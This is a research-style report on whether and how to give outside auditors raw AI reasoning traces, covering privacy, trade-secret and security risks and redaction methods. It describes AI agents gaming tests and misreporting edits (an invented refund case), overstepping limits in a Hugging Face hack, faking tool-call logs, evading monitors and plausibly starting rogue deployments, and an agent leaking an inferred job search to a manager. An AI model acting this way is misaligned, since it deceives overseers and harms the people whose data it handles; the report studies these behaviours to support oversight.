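# Sharing raw AI reasoning traces with auditors: privacy, trade-secret and security costs, and how to reduce them

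## What raw reasoning traces are and why auditors ask for them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes working notes before it answers. Like any language model, it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. On a hard problem, the model restates the question, tries an approach, checks the result and abandons the approach if it fails, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for programmers who use its Claude models. It then writes its answer, drawing on the notes. The unedited notes are the raw reasoning trace, which researchers also call the chain of thought.

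Step-by-step reasoning in AI models began as a prompting technique. In 2022, researchers at Google Brain and the University of Tokyo found that adding the words "Let's think step by step" before the model's answer raised scores on mathematics benchmarks by as much as 340%, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025). Developers then began training models to reason this way. OpenAI trained its o1 model by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) describes how this training taught o1 to correct its mistakes, split hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when stuck. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, while o1 solved 74% with a single attempt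 at each.

The notes can be much longer than the answer. A model may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens for one response, according to *Reasoning models*, OpenAI's guide for programmers. In the guide's sample billing record, reasoning accounts for 1,024 of the 1,186 tokens the model produced.

### One task, three texts

Suppose a shop asks an AI model to fix a failing test in its refund software and tells it to change nothing outside the "billing" folder. This case and the three texts below are invented.

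| Text | What the model, or its summariser, wrote |
|---|---|
| Raw reasoning trace | Refund test expects 19.99, gets 19.98. Log has the order: Maria Okafor, card ending 4471. So the function rounds down. Real fix is in the shared currency library but I'm only allowed to edit billing. Could just change the expected value in the test file. That's outside billing too. Hmm. These order numbers are too neat, this is probably an exercise, and a grader will only look at whether the test passes. Change it to 19.98, call it a correction. |
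| Reasoning summary | I traced the failing refund test to a one-cent rounding difference and weighed several ways to resolve it. Updating the expected value brings the test into line with how the software currently behaves. |
| Final answer | The refund test now passes. Its expected value was off by one cent, so I corrected it. |

The summary contains nothing false, but it omits that the model was aware of the shop's instruction when it broke it, that it suspected a test, and that it chose the word "correction" for a change it had just distinguished from the real fix. The summary also leaves out Maria Okafor's name and card number, which is an advantage for privacy.

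A reasoning summary is a shortened or rewritten version of the trace, usually written by another model. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve "the key ideas" of the reasoning. The summarising model may not treat a passing admission as a key idea, and someone who has only the summary cannot check whether one was left out. The Social Science Research Council complained in June 2025 that no tool existed for measuring how faithful the summaries were to the full text. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues, 2026) recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models and found it more detailed than the official summaries. Any summary would be expected to omit detail, and this finding does not show how often the missing detail is the kind an auditor needs.

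### What an agent's transcript adds

Many reasoning models now work as agents, carrying out tasks by calling tools, for instance to open a file, run a program or search the web. The model writes some reasoning, calls a tool, receives the result and repeats the cycle, perhaps hundreds of times. The full record of a run, called the transcript, contains the instructions, reasoning, tool calls, tool results and answers.

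Much of the transcript consists of tool results, which contain text that the model did not write. In the refund case, the transcript would include the shop's source code, the test file before and after the edit, and the whole order log, which covers every customer and not only the one the model mentioned. Where several agents work together, it also includes their messages to one another, which can matter a great deal. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They coordinated on a shared message board that nobody had approved, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

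An auditor usually needs the reasoning and the actions together. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test for agents that secretly pursue their own goals, gives its grader the complete log of each run. The grading instructions describe the internal reasoning as critical for identifying intent and the tool calls as critical for identifying what the agent finally did. A grader needs the tool calls to tell whether a model carried out a plan or only considered it, and the reasoning to tell why it acted.

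### How the traces went out of sight

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, and hid its reasoning from the start. ChatGPT users saw a summary written by a model. Developers using OpenAI's API saw no reasoning, though they paid for every token of it. Willison called this frustrating in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, went the other way in January 2025 and showed the full reasoning of its R1 model to everyone. Users liked it, and the Social Science Research Council credits R1 with putting pressure on Western developers to open theirs. For a while Anthropic did. Its Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned the full text, but the Claude 4 models that followed in 2025 returned summaries, a change set out in AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business. (The Council's essay of June 2025 still praised Anthropic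 for showing everything, which by then was true only of its older models.)

Since then access has narrowed further. On Anthropic's newer models, the reasoning field is empty unless the customer asks for a summary, and no setting returns the raw text. If a customer asks any of several recent models to repeat its reasoning in the answer, the system may refuse and record the request as attempted "reasoning extraction". OpenAI and Google also supply summaries only on request. Google's *Gemini thinking* explains that customers pay for the full reasoning but can read only the summary.

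All three companies can also send the customer an encrypted copy of the reasoning. A model needs its earlier notes to continue a long task, so the customer's software stores the encrypted copy and sends it back with the next request, and the company's servers decrypt it. A business that is willing to let an auditor read its AI agent's traces may therefore have them on its own disks but be unable to decrypt them, so the auditor has to ask the model's developer.

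Models with published weights are the exception, because anyone can run them on their own machines and read everything they output, including their reasoning. OpenAI has released some of these models. Its *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that they write their reasoning to one channel and their answer to another, and leaves it to whoever runs the model to keep the two separate.

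### The developers' reasons and the critics' reply

When OpenAI launched o1, it explained why it was hiding the model's raw chain of thought from users. The company hoped to monitor the chain of thought for signs of trouble, such as the model manipulating a user. For that to work, the model had to be free to write its reasoning in unaltered form, so OpenAI could not train it to keep that reasoning polite or compliant with company policy. Without such training, the reasoning might contain things OpenAI would not want to show users. The company said it made the decision after weighing user experience, "competitive advantage" and the option of monitoring, and it acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages.

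Anthropic's explanation is shorter. It says summaries give customers the benefits of the reasoning while "preventing misuse". *Extended thinking*, Anthropic's earlier guide for the Claude 4 models, used the same phrase, and neither guide specifies the misuse. Google's guide gives no reason.

Critics answer that hiding the traces is a commercial choice. In an essay, the Social Science Research Council accepts that OpenAI had a safety motive, but says the company also wanted to stay ahead of rivals and stop them from training cheaper models on the reasoning. It concludes that competitive pressure should not override the disclosure on which public trust depends. OpenAI had openly named competitive advantage as a reason, so the dispute is over how much that motive mattered, which outsiders cannot measure. DeepSeek's example shows that a developer can make raw traces visible to everyone and be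 popular for it. It is weaker evidence of how much a developer loses by doing so, since a company trying to catch up gives away less by publishing than the leader does.

Much of this dispute doesn't apply to auditors. OpenAI's safety argument is against showing raw traces to the general public, because embarrassing passages would create pressure to train the model not to produce them. A few auditors bound by confidentiality would create far less of that pressure, though perhaps some if they may publish what they find. The argument also assumes that someone should read the traces. Auditors dispute whether that reader should always be an employee of the developer.

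### What the raw text can tell an auditor

In this report, an auditor is any outside person or body that checks a developer's safety claims, whether a non-profit such as METR, a commercial firm or a government institute. Many of those claims are about how a model behaves. A developer may say that its model follows instructions, that it behaves in real use as it did in tests, and that the company's monitoring would catch the model if it did otherwise.

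In the refund case, an auditor can establish from the edited test file that the model changed something outside the permitted folder. The model may have lost track of the instruction halfway through a long task, or it may have written the instruction down and then ignored it. The edited file fits both explanations equally well, but the developer would need a different remedy for each. A model that loses track of instructions needs to get better at retaining them during long tasks, whereas one that knowingly breaks them to pass a test may have learned to do so from the rewards in its training. The auditor can tell which problem to investigate from the line "I'm only allowed to edit billing" in the reasoning trace.

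The remark about the neat order numbers also bears on how much the test can show. If a model writes that a task is probably an exercise, its behaviour on that task is weaker evidence of what it will do with real customers. An auditor who saw only answers and actions would count a well-behaved run as a pass without learning that the model had identified the test.

Raw text also lets an auditor check the developer's safeguards. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other institutions (Crouse, *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box*, 2025), describes a monitor as an automated system that reads a model's reasoning and flags suspicious cases, so that the developer can block the response, replace it with a safer action or look more closely. Suppose a developer announces that its monitor raised no alarm all month. Either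 the model behaved well or the monitor missed something, and an auditor can tell which only by reading a share of the same traces and looking for cases the monitor should have flagged.

A trace is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer, but METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* argues that most safety analyses may not need a complete one.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have already given METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Three of the four withhold raw chains of thought from paying customers. METR has since asked that investigators of serious incidents also get complete transcripts, the ability to run the models involved, and interviews with staff, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause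 investigations*.

### Whose interests collide

Users want to know that the agents they rely on are safe, but they also want their files and conversations to stay private. Many of the people who appear in a transcript are not users. Maria Okafor bought something from a shop, and nobody asked her whether an AI model, let alone an auditor, could read her order. The developer wants a credible outside verdict without revealing its methods or its customers' secrets. For now, it also decides what the auditor sees, even though it is the one being audited. The auditor wants enough raw text to defend its conclusions and enough freedom to publish them. The public will probably never read a trace, so it depends on the auditor's judgement, and it would bear part of the harm if dangerous material leaked.

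Giving auditors access creates privacy, trade-secret and security risks. Traces and transcripts can expose personal data, passwords and confidential files to people the owners never agreed to share them with. A competitor who obtained the traces could use them for distillation, which means training one model on another's output to copy its abilities. A trace can also contain hazardous information that the model worked out but withheld from its answer, or details of the developer's safeguards that would help someone get around them.

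## Deciding which traces an audit needs

How much an audit exposes depends first on which traces the auditor asks for. Traces from a test the auditor wrote involve no real customer's refund, while a week of a shop's live traffic may involve thousands of refunds. An auditor who asks only for the traces needed to answer the audit's question will have less to redact and secure.

An auditor can start with the claim under audit and work out what the developer's records would contain if it were false. The audit then needs only the least revealing material that would show this. For example, if a developer says that its monitor scanned every customer conversation in September, the auditor can compare the number of scans with the number of conversations, without reading anything a customer wrote. If the claim is false, there will be fewer scans than conversations. Totals can't test a claim that the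 monitor caught every serious case, so someone has to read some of the conversations it passed as harmless.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading developers, similarly recommends that access be proportional to the risk and to the degree of confidence the audit is meant to provide.

### Four sources of traces

Traces can come from runs the auditor starts, from training, from the developer's own use of its agents, or from customers. The privacy, trade-secret and security risks differ so much between these sources that a promise of "access to traces" means little unless it specifies the source.

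| Source | Personal data | Trade secrets | Hazardous or security-sensitive content | What it can test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the auditor starts | None from users | The model's way of reasoning | High if the test concerns weapons or hacking | What the model can do, and how it behaves in tests |
| Training runs | Usually little, depending on the tasks | Highest: tasks, grading methods and rewards | Tricks the model found for cheating or escaping | How a behaviour arose |
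| The developer's internal agent work | Staff names and messages | Source code, plans and unreleased research | Passwords and details of safeguards | Whether agents behave inside the company |
| Customer traffic | Highest: users and the people they mention | The model's way of reasoning, plus customers' own secrets | Whatever users asked about | Whether the model and the monitor work in real use |

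It makes sense to begin with runs that the auditor starts, because the auditor writes the prompts and can leave real people out of them. These runs also provide plenty of traces to read. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes a review of 6,390 transcripts from the institute's own tests. The institute found refusals and faulty tool use, either of which can make a model look less capable than it is.

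Even these runs contain raw reasoning that a competitor could train on, so the auditor has to keep it secure. In August 2026, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. Attackers could in principle have accessed some sensitive model output, though METR believes they did not. The other drawback is that a model may recognise that it is being tested, as the model in the refund case did.

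Training traces reveal the most about how a developer makes its models. In its report on the Hugging Face hack, METR notes that OpenAI removed some context about how it had trained and used the main model involved, on intellectual-property grounds. But some questions can only be answered from training traces. For example, OpenAI's agents had been using unapproved message boards in training since May, two months before the hack, and an auditor would need the training traces to find out whether training taught them to do so. Anthropic says that its embedded evaluators will be able to observe training, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

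A developer's internal agents work on its source code and unreleased research, so their traces contain company secrets throughout, along with messages from staff who never expected an outsider to read them. Auditors should usually request customer traffic last, because they need it to check claims about real use but seldom to check claims about what a model can do.

A trace's source gives only a first estimate of how sensitive the trace is, because any agent that can reach the internet can bring other people's data into a run that started without any. The agents that attacked Hugging Face began with tasks from a hacking benchmark called ExploitGym, and no customer was involved. One of them then found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the shared board.

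### How much access audits and proposals have assumed

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, is a useful case because METR had broad access and a well-defined question. METR received raw chains of thought from the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information that included how the companies used the models internally, according to its *Progress Report* (2026). It examined whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down.

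Much of the evidence came from METR's own tests. To learn how agents had behaved elsewhere, METR used system cards (the safety reports that developers publish with a model) and incidents that the companies reported to it privately. This arrangement exposed fairly little private data and few trade secrets, but METR could count an incident only if a company noticed it and chose to report it. METR then wrote a private report for each company, which could approve what non-public evidence would be disclosed, as METR explained when it released the public version. Readers of that version can't tell how much evidence stayed private.

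Auditors need more access after an incident. On July 28, 2026, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*, which sets out the questions an outside investigation should answer and the access it might require. Besides transcripts, interviews and use of the models, METR wants investigators to be able to run classifiers over the training data, as The Decoder reported. These classifiers are AI models instructed to sort records by content, and investigators could use them to count how often similar incidents happened during training. For a deeper investigation, METR suggests ablations, in which the developer removes part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

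Two items on this list reveal less than they might seem to. A classifier can return a count, so the investigator may learn how common a behaviour was without reading much of the training data. METR also asks for complete transcripts "or environments". An environment is the set-up in which the agent worked, including its files, tools and instructions. An investigator who has the environment and the model can recreate the incident and read fresh traces, possibly with invented names in place of real ones. However, a rerun may go differently, so it cannot replace the transcript as a record of what happened in the original incident.

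Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which rank audits by how much confidence they can provide. Each level includes all the access given at the levels below it.

| Level | Length and rough cost | Traces and related records | What the audit may still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Chain of thought from the auditor's own queries, with safety filters on or off | Any intentional concealment |
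| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs; information on past incidents | Problems outside the samples; long-running concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Detailed logs, training data and authority to examine any system | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs across the company, with short-notice inspections | Evasion methods that nobody has anticipated |

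Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the cost figures are loose estimates. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they considered the two higher levels not yet feasible.

Even AAL-1, the lowest level, includes the chain of thought, but only from runs that the auditor starts. AAL-2 adds samples from training. Customer conversations are not listed as typical access at either level, though information about a past incident could contain some. A first audit on this scale would not normally include them, so users' privacy is a weak reason for a developer to refuse all trace access. Trade secrets are a stronger reason, since they are at stake from AAL-1 upwards.

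### When something less than the trace will do

A developer may offer summaries, its monitor's verdicts, counts, or selected excerpts instead of raw traces. Each is good enough for some claims, and an auditor should accept it for those claims.

Summaries can show what a run was about, but they can't establish whether the model believed its own explanation, because an AI summariser tends to accept that explanation. METR used AI agents to analyse roughly 1,300 transcripts from the Hugging Face hack, many of them millions of tokens long, and found that the analysing model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. "It was very credulous," METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. Such a summariser would report the refund edit as a correction because the model called it one. METR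 caught errors by spot-checking the analysis against the raw text, which an auditor who had received only the analysis could not have done.

An auditor who sees only the monitor's verdicts can check how many alarms the developer followed up, but not what the monitor missed. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught the agents behind the hack if it had been running. That may well be true, but testing it requires running the monitor on the transcripts from the hack and comparing its alarms with what the agents wrote and did.

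Counts show the scale of a problem but not the reason for it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Before METR's investigation, The Decoder reported that their goal was to steal the benchmark's solutions. After studying the raw reasoning, METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The developer needs to know which goal the agents had, because securing the answer keys better wouldn't stop agents that are trying to fool the scorer.

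A single excerpt can disprove a claim that something never happens, but it can't establish how often it happens. The excerpt may also be unclear on its own. METR found snippets of reasoning hard to interpret without a lot of the surrounding text.

### How far auditors can trust the traces

Giving auditors this access is justified only if the traces are informative. A trace may be unfaithful, meaning it does not match the computation that produced the answer, or illegible, meaning a person can't follow it. Researchers also measure controllability, which is how well a model can control what appears in its reasoning. A model with high controllability could keep incriminating remarks out of the trace an auditor reads.

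The evidence from the first half of 2026 was fairly encouraging. In the Frontier Risk Report, METR found that the most advanced models relied on natural-language reasoning for hard tasks. It concluded from information about the models' architecture that none of the companies' best models could carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible, though METR could not verify this. Separately, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which are roughly equivalent to a model's chain of thought.

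In the Hugging Face hack, the reasoning was in one respect more reliable than the record of actions. At least 20% of the agents whose transcripts METR had were clearly interested in tampering with those transcripts, and about 7% succeeded in faking some tool calls, so that the log showed one command while another ran. All the fakes METR found were small and obvious tests, though it couldn't rule out subtler ones. The agents planned the tampering openly in their reasoning, which they seemed to have no interest in disguising. But one wondered whether "our thoughts aren't necessarily logged", and agents that expected someone to read their thoughts might have been less open.

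Even a frank trace doesn't prove bad intent. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating such incidents, points out that a bad action may have a harmless explanation, and that researchers who looked into worrying behaviour have mostly found one. The related paper *Model Incrimination* proposes a procedure for telling whether the explanation is harmless and tries it in six test environments. The investigator reads the chain of thought for hypotheses about why the model acted as it did, then changes the environment to see whether the behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts. In the refund case, an investigator could make the shop's order numbers less regular. If the model then stopped editing the test file, its suspicion that this was an exercise probably played a part. Auditors can do this only if they can run the model, which is one reason to ask for the model as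 well as the transcripts. In the Hugging Face investigation, METR could not query the main model.

Developers also depend on readable reasoning for their own safety claims. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two models to reason about a set of anti-scheming rules before acting. Covert actions, in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts relevant information, fell from 13% to 0.4% for the o3 model. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) warns that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have distorted this result, and that the work relies on being able to read and trust the reasoning. If the reasoning can no longer be read or trusted, both OpenAI and outsiders will have trouble checking such a figure.

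OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, "shows a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability, according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The system card, as quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, defines monitorability as how far the reasoning contains evidence of the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI measured it in ordinary conditions and in adversarial ones, where it gave the model an incentive to evade the monitor. It also reported that Astra can complete many more tasks with no written reasoning. Controllability rose from 16.1% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to 60.9% for Astra, according to the trade publication Forkast, which describes the rise as an improvement, although it is a setback for anyone trying to catch a deceptive model.

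OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* says that models of this class could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, though this finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so. It also says that OpenAI has seen no sign of reasoning hidden inside innocent-looking text, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. These points are reassuring, but part of the evidence for them presumably comes from the kind of monitoring that has become less reliable.

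Google DeepMind describes a milder change. Davies and Bearman report that it called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models but said the reasoning remained legible and informative. METR's encouraging findings from the spring are about earlier models, so an auditor shouldn't assume they hold for Astra. Press reports say that Astra has a "looped" architecture, which lets a model do more of its reasoning before it writes anything down. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this. If it is true, the architectural argument that METR relied on in May would need rechecking.

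### Whether weaker traces justify less access

A developer could use this evidence to argue for giving auditors less. An Astra trace exposes a customer as much as an older model's trace did, so if auditors learn less from it, a rule that weighs exposure against usefulness seems to favour withholding it.

Davies and Bearman argue that outsiders need the traces to check whether they have become less informative. Scores for readability, faithfulness and the monitor's success all measure the reasoning text, and developers now mostly calculate them with private tests that nobody else can repeat. Without access, an auditor would have to accept the developer's word on how far monitorability had fallen, and then accept less access because of it. Companies would also have an incentive to build models whose reasoning is harder to read, since doing so could reduce outside scrutiny. Daniel Kokotajlo,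 a former OpenAI researcher, worries in Fortune (2026) that "others might" go further in that direction even if OpenAI does not. Embarrassment may not deter companies. OpenAI published the bad news about Astra, drew heavy criticism and released the model anyway.

This reply supports giving auditors full access to the reasoning in runs they start themselves, together with details of the model's architecture, which Davies and Bearman also ask for. It does not by itself justify reading customer traffic, because an auditor can make all of these measurements on its own prompts.

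For customer traffic, the auditor can use a test called uplift, which compares a monitor that sees a model's reasoning and actions with one that sees only the actions. This test can also run on the auditor's own prompts. If the reasoning hardly improves detection on those prompts, the auditor has little reason to request it in customers' traces. Leaving it out would mainly benefit the developer, which would keep its trade secrets. It would do little to protect customers, because most of their data is in the tool results, which the auditor would still need.

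The decline also affects some uses of a trace more than others. If a model writes that it is about to disguise an edit, that remains a strong lead, however rarely models write such things. A clean trace loses value, because a model that can reason without writing, or can choose what it writes, may leave nothing suspicious behind. An auditor of such a model has to rely more on complete records of its actions, experiments with the model, and information about how it was built and trained. A developer whose traces have become less informative should expect auditors to ask for more of this material, some of which is more sensitive than the reasoning.

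## Finding and removing personal data and credentials

Redaction means removing or paraphrasing parts of a trace before someone else sees it. To redact personal data (information tied to an identifiable person) or credentials (passwords, and the keys that programs use to log in), a developer must first find them. This is harder in a reasoning trace than in a database, where names and birth dates have separate columns. A single sentence in a trace can contain a name, a password and a guess about someone's health.

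### How private details enter a trace

Most private details in a trace are copies of something the model has just read. *Leaky Thoughts* (Green, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 20 invented people, each with 26 details such as name, age and health conditions. Each prompt gave a model one person's profile, a task such as booking a restaurant table or a medical appointment, and a question about whether to share one of the details. For example, a doctor may need to know the person's age, but a restaurant does not. With eight tasks, there were 4,160 prompts.

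Across eight reasoning models, 19% to 78% of the traces contained at least one of the person's details. The researchers sorted the leaks in 100 of these traces by cause and found that about three quarters were plain recollection. For example, when asked for the user's age, the model wrote it down before considering whether to reveal it.

Models also repeat details irrelevant to the question. Otroshi Shahreza (2026), in *Red-Teaming a Sovereign LLM, Its Reasoning and Its Training Stages*, put the records of three invented people into the standing instructions of an assistant for a hospital, tax office or similar body. When a user asked about the deadline for a form, Olmo 3 7B Think repeated someone else's record in its reasoning or answer in 32% of replies. Six other models did so in 0% to 7% of replies.

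Files and tool results can put personal data about people who never used the model into a trace. In one trace that Panfilov and colleagues recovered, a model working through a hair salon's accounts listed clients by name, with the treatment each had bought and the price. Data from stored memory, the notes that some assistants keep from earlier sessions, is harder to notice because someone checking only the current conversation would have no reason to look for it. Another of the recovered traces contains the network address of a user's database server, which the model had taken from memory.

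A model can also infer a private fact that nobody stated. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent preparing an expense report. The agent finds a restaurant charge on the bank statement, a matching lunch in the calendar, a contact card showing that the lunch guest recruits for a competitor, and a web search about whether non-compete clauses are valid. It concludes that the user is looking for another job and includes this in a report to the user's manager.

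### How much the reasoning adds to the rest of the transcript

Panfilov and colleagues made the largest measurement on real sessions, using 6,708 agent sessions that people had posted on GitHub and Hugging Face. The sessions held 315,320 blocks of hidden reasoning, which were readable because of a flaw that the developers have since fixed. The researchers found at least one private item in 1,028 blocks (0.3%) and in 328 sessions (4.9%). Both figures include benchmark sessions, in which an agent takes a standard test and the personal data may belong to an invented person.

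Excluding benchmark sessions, the researchers counted 704 distinct private items, 64 of which appeared only in the reasoning, not in the visible chat. The paper's headline totals of 367 pieces of personal information and 182 credentials include benchmark sessions, so they are higher than the matching figures below.

| Kind of item | Distinct items in genuine user sessions | Found only in the reasoning |
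|---|---|---|
| Personal information (names, addresses, emails and so on) | 204 | 13 |
| Credentials (keys, passwords, access tokens) | 126 | 16 |
| File and repository paths | 279 | 24 |
| Other technical identifiers | 72 | 6 |
| Other | 23 | 5 |

A file path often reveals little by itself, so the figure of 704 somewhat overstates the harm. But the owners had chosen to publish these sessions, perhaps after cleaning some of them, and the researchers expect private logs to hold more.

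Of the 62 API keys (the passwords that programs use), 11 appeared only in the reasoning. The owners may have deleted these keys from the visible text without knowing about the encrypted copies, or the model may have supplied them from memory. Either way, the owners could not read the encrypted blocks, so they could have removed a key only by deleting the whole block that contained it. A business that wants to remove only the secrets and keep the rest of its agent's reasoning for an audit therefore needs the developer's help.

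The other 640 items were also in the visible chat, so deleting all the reasoning from these sessions would have left 91% of the private items in place.

Two studies with invented data found larger shares, but they compared the reasoning with the final answer alone. Otroshi Shahreza tested Apertus, a Swiss "sovereign" model that public bodies can run themselves, and models from other families. The assistant's instructions forbade it to give one person's data to another, and the user then asked for someone else's data in various ways. Across eight models from four families, the protected data appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in 3% to 49% of replies. The share was 7% for the smaller version of Apertus and 20% for the larger one. The model at 49%, Olmo 3.1 32B Think, almost never leaked anything in its answers, so a test of answers alone would have rated it among the safest.

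Qiao and colleagues gave four reasoning models 1,000 tasks like the expense report. In each task, a combination of tool results supported a sensitive conclusion that no single result supported and that the task did not require. Of the 4,000 pairs of trace and answer, 2,855 revealed the conclusion in both, 440 (11.0%) only in the trace and 402 only in the answer. The researchers built every task to make such a conclusion available, so these figures don't measure how often such disclosures happen in real use.

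In both studies, the records were in the instructions or the tool results, which an auditor with the full transcript would receive anyway. In the expense case, the trace adds the model's own conclusion. An auditor skimming a bank statement and a calendar might never work out that an employee wants to leave, but would learn it from one line of reasoning.

### Asking the model to leave private data out

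Instructing models to keep private details out of their reasoning has mostly failed, though it would be simpler than removing the details afterwards. Green and colleagues told eight models to replace real details with placeholders such as "name" or "address". Six of the models used a placeholder in fewer than 1% of their traces, and the highest rate was about 5%, for DeepSeek-R1. Otroshi Shahreza tested a rule against repeating personal data in the reasoning on seven models. The share of replies with protected data in the reasoning but not the answer did not fall significantly for any of them, and for one it rose from 13% to 17%.

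Asking an agent to remove the secrets from a conversation can put another copy of them in its reasoning trace. The model rereads the history and lists in its hidden reasoning the values it needs to remove, so they remain there even when the visible text is clean. Panfilov and colleagues saw this repeatedly. A model can also copy a secret while reminding itself not to reveal it. In one trace, the model noticed that a user had pasted a key into the chat, wrote out the whole key, and added, "I should NOT repeat the key in my response."

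Longer reasoning doesn't solve this either. Green and colleagues made three models reason for longer by inserting a word such as "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop. As they raised the reasoning budget from 175 to 1,050 tokens, the models' score for keeping private details out of their answers rose by 9.85 percentage points on average, but the share of traces containing at least one private detail also rose, by 12.35 points. The researchers suggest that a model goes over the private data again when it reconsiders whether to share it, and often decides not to.

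These were openly available models from 2025, and they were made to reason for longer than they normally would. Current models may write tens of thousands of reasoning tokens by default, so the exact figures won't carry over. Still, the result is a reason not to judge how much sensitive data a trace contains by looking at the model's answers. If a developer's model now reveals less of this data in its answers, its traces may need more redaction than before.

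Green and colleagues also tried replacing every private detail in the reasoning with a placeholder after the model finished reasoning but before it answered. The answers scored about 3 points higher on privacy but about 8 points lower on sharing the details that the task called for. An auditor's copy doesn't have this problem, because the developer can redact it after the model has answered.

Training might keep customers' names out of a model's reasoning even if instructions don't. But the model may also learn a more general habit of leaving things out, which would be a problem for auditors.

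### Removing the data step by step

The developer should start with the whole transcript in readable form, because removing Maria Okafor's name from the reasoning doesn't protect her if it remains in the order log. The developer should also cancel and replace any working password or key that turns up, so that if redaction misses it somewhere, it is of little use to whoever finds it.

The first search usually uses patterns, which are rules describing the form of a piece of text. Patterns suit items with a fixed form, such as email addresses, payment card numbers and keys that always begin with the same letters. Even these take some care. To detect leaks, Otroshi Shahreza had to match Swiss social security numbers however they were punctuated, birth dates in several formats, and diagnoses by word stems in several languages. When two people shared a diagnosis, the rule assigned it to the nearest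 name. Matching was harder because models reasoned in English about German, French or Italian records and sometimes translated them.

Pattern matching misses passwords that look like ordinary words, and it misses inferred facts altogether. Otroshi Shahreza had users ask how many years older or younger another person was. The answer is a number, with no identifier for a pattern to match. To tell disclosure from guessing, the study tested each question on two versions of a record that differed in one fact. The smaller Apertus model answered correctly for both versions in 26% of pairs without reasoning and 91% with reasoning.

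A model's refusal to answer can reveal private information. When a user asked whether another person had a mental-health diagnosis, Qwen3 32B refused for 75% of the people who had one and 25% of those who didn't. In most other cases it answered no. A redactor looking for names and diagnoses would find nothing to remove in such a refusal.

A language model can catch some sensitive items that pattern matching misses, because it can take the meaning of a passage into account. Panfilov and colleagues used two models in sequence. They instructed the first to report anything sensitive, and it flagged 27,165 blocks, or 8.6% of the total. Many of these were false alarms, such as dummy keys or the name of a setting with no value attached. A second model then checked 6,950 of the flagged blocks and found a real item in 1,028 of them, about 15%. Those 1,028 blocks are about 0.3% of the total, but the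 true share could be higher because the paper doesn't report results for the other flagged blocks.

The second check makes sense for counting leaks, but it is less clearly useful for redaction, because a real secret that the second model wrongly clears stays in the trace. A developer could instead remove everything the first model flags. In this study, that would have altered about 26 times as many blocks as had a confirmed private item, and removed much that auditors need. File and repository paths made up 31,380 of the 76,778 items the first model flagged, and the second check confirmed only 373 of those paths as private. In the refund case, the file path is the evidence that the model edited something outside the billing folder.

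Detectors also seem less dependable on reasoning than on answers. Otroshi Shahreza compared the fixed rules with two language models acting as judges. Both judges agreed with the rules about 95% of the time on answers, but on reasoning one agreed 85% of the time and the other 74%. Part of the gap arises because the rules deliberately ignore some mentions that the judges counted, such as a diagnosis the user had already named in the question. Not all the disagreements are errors, but they are a reason to concentrate human checking on the reasoning.

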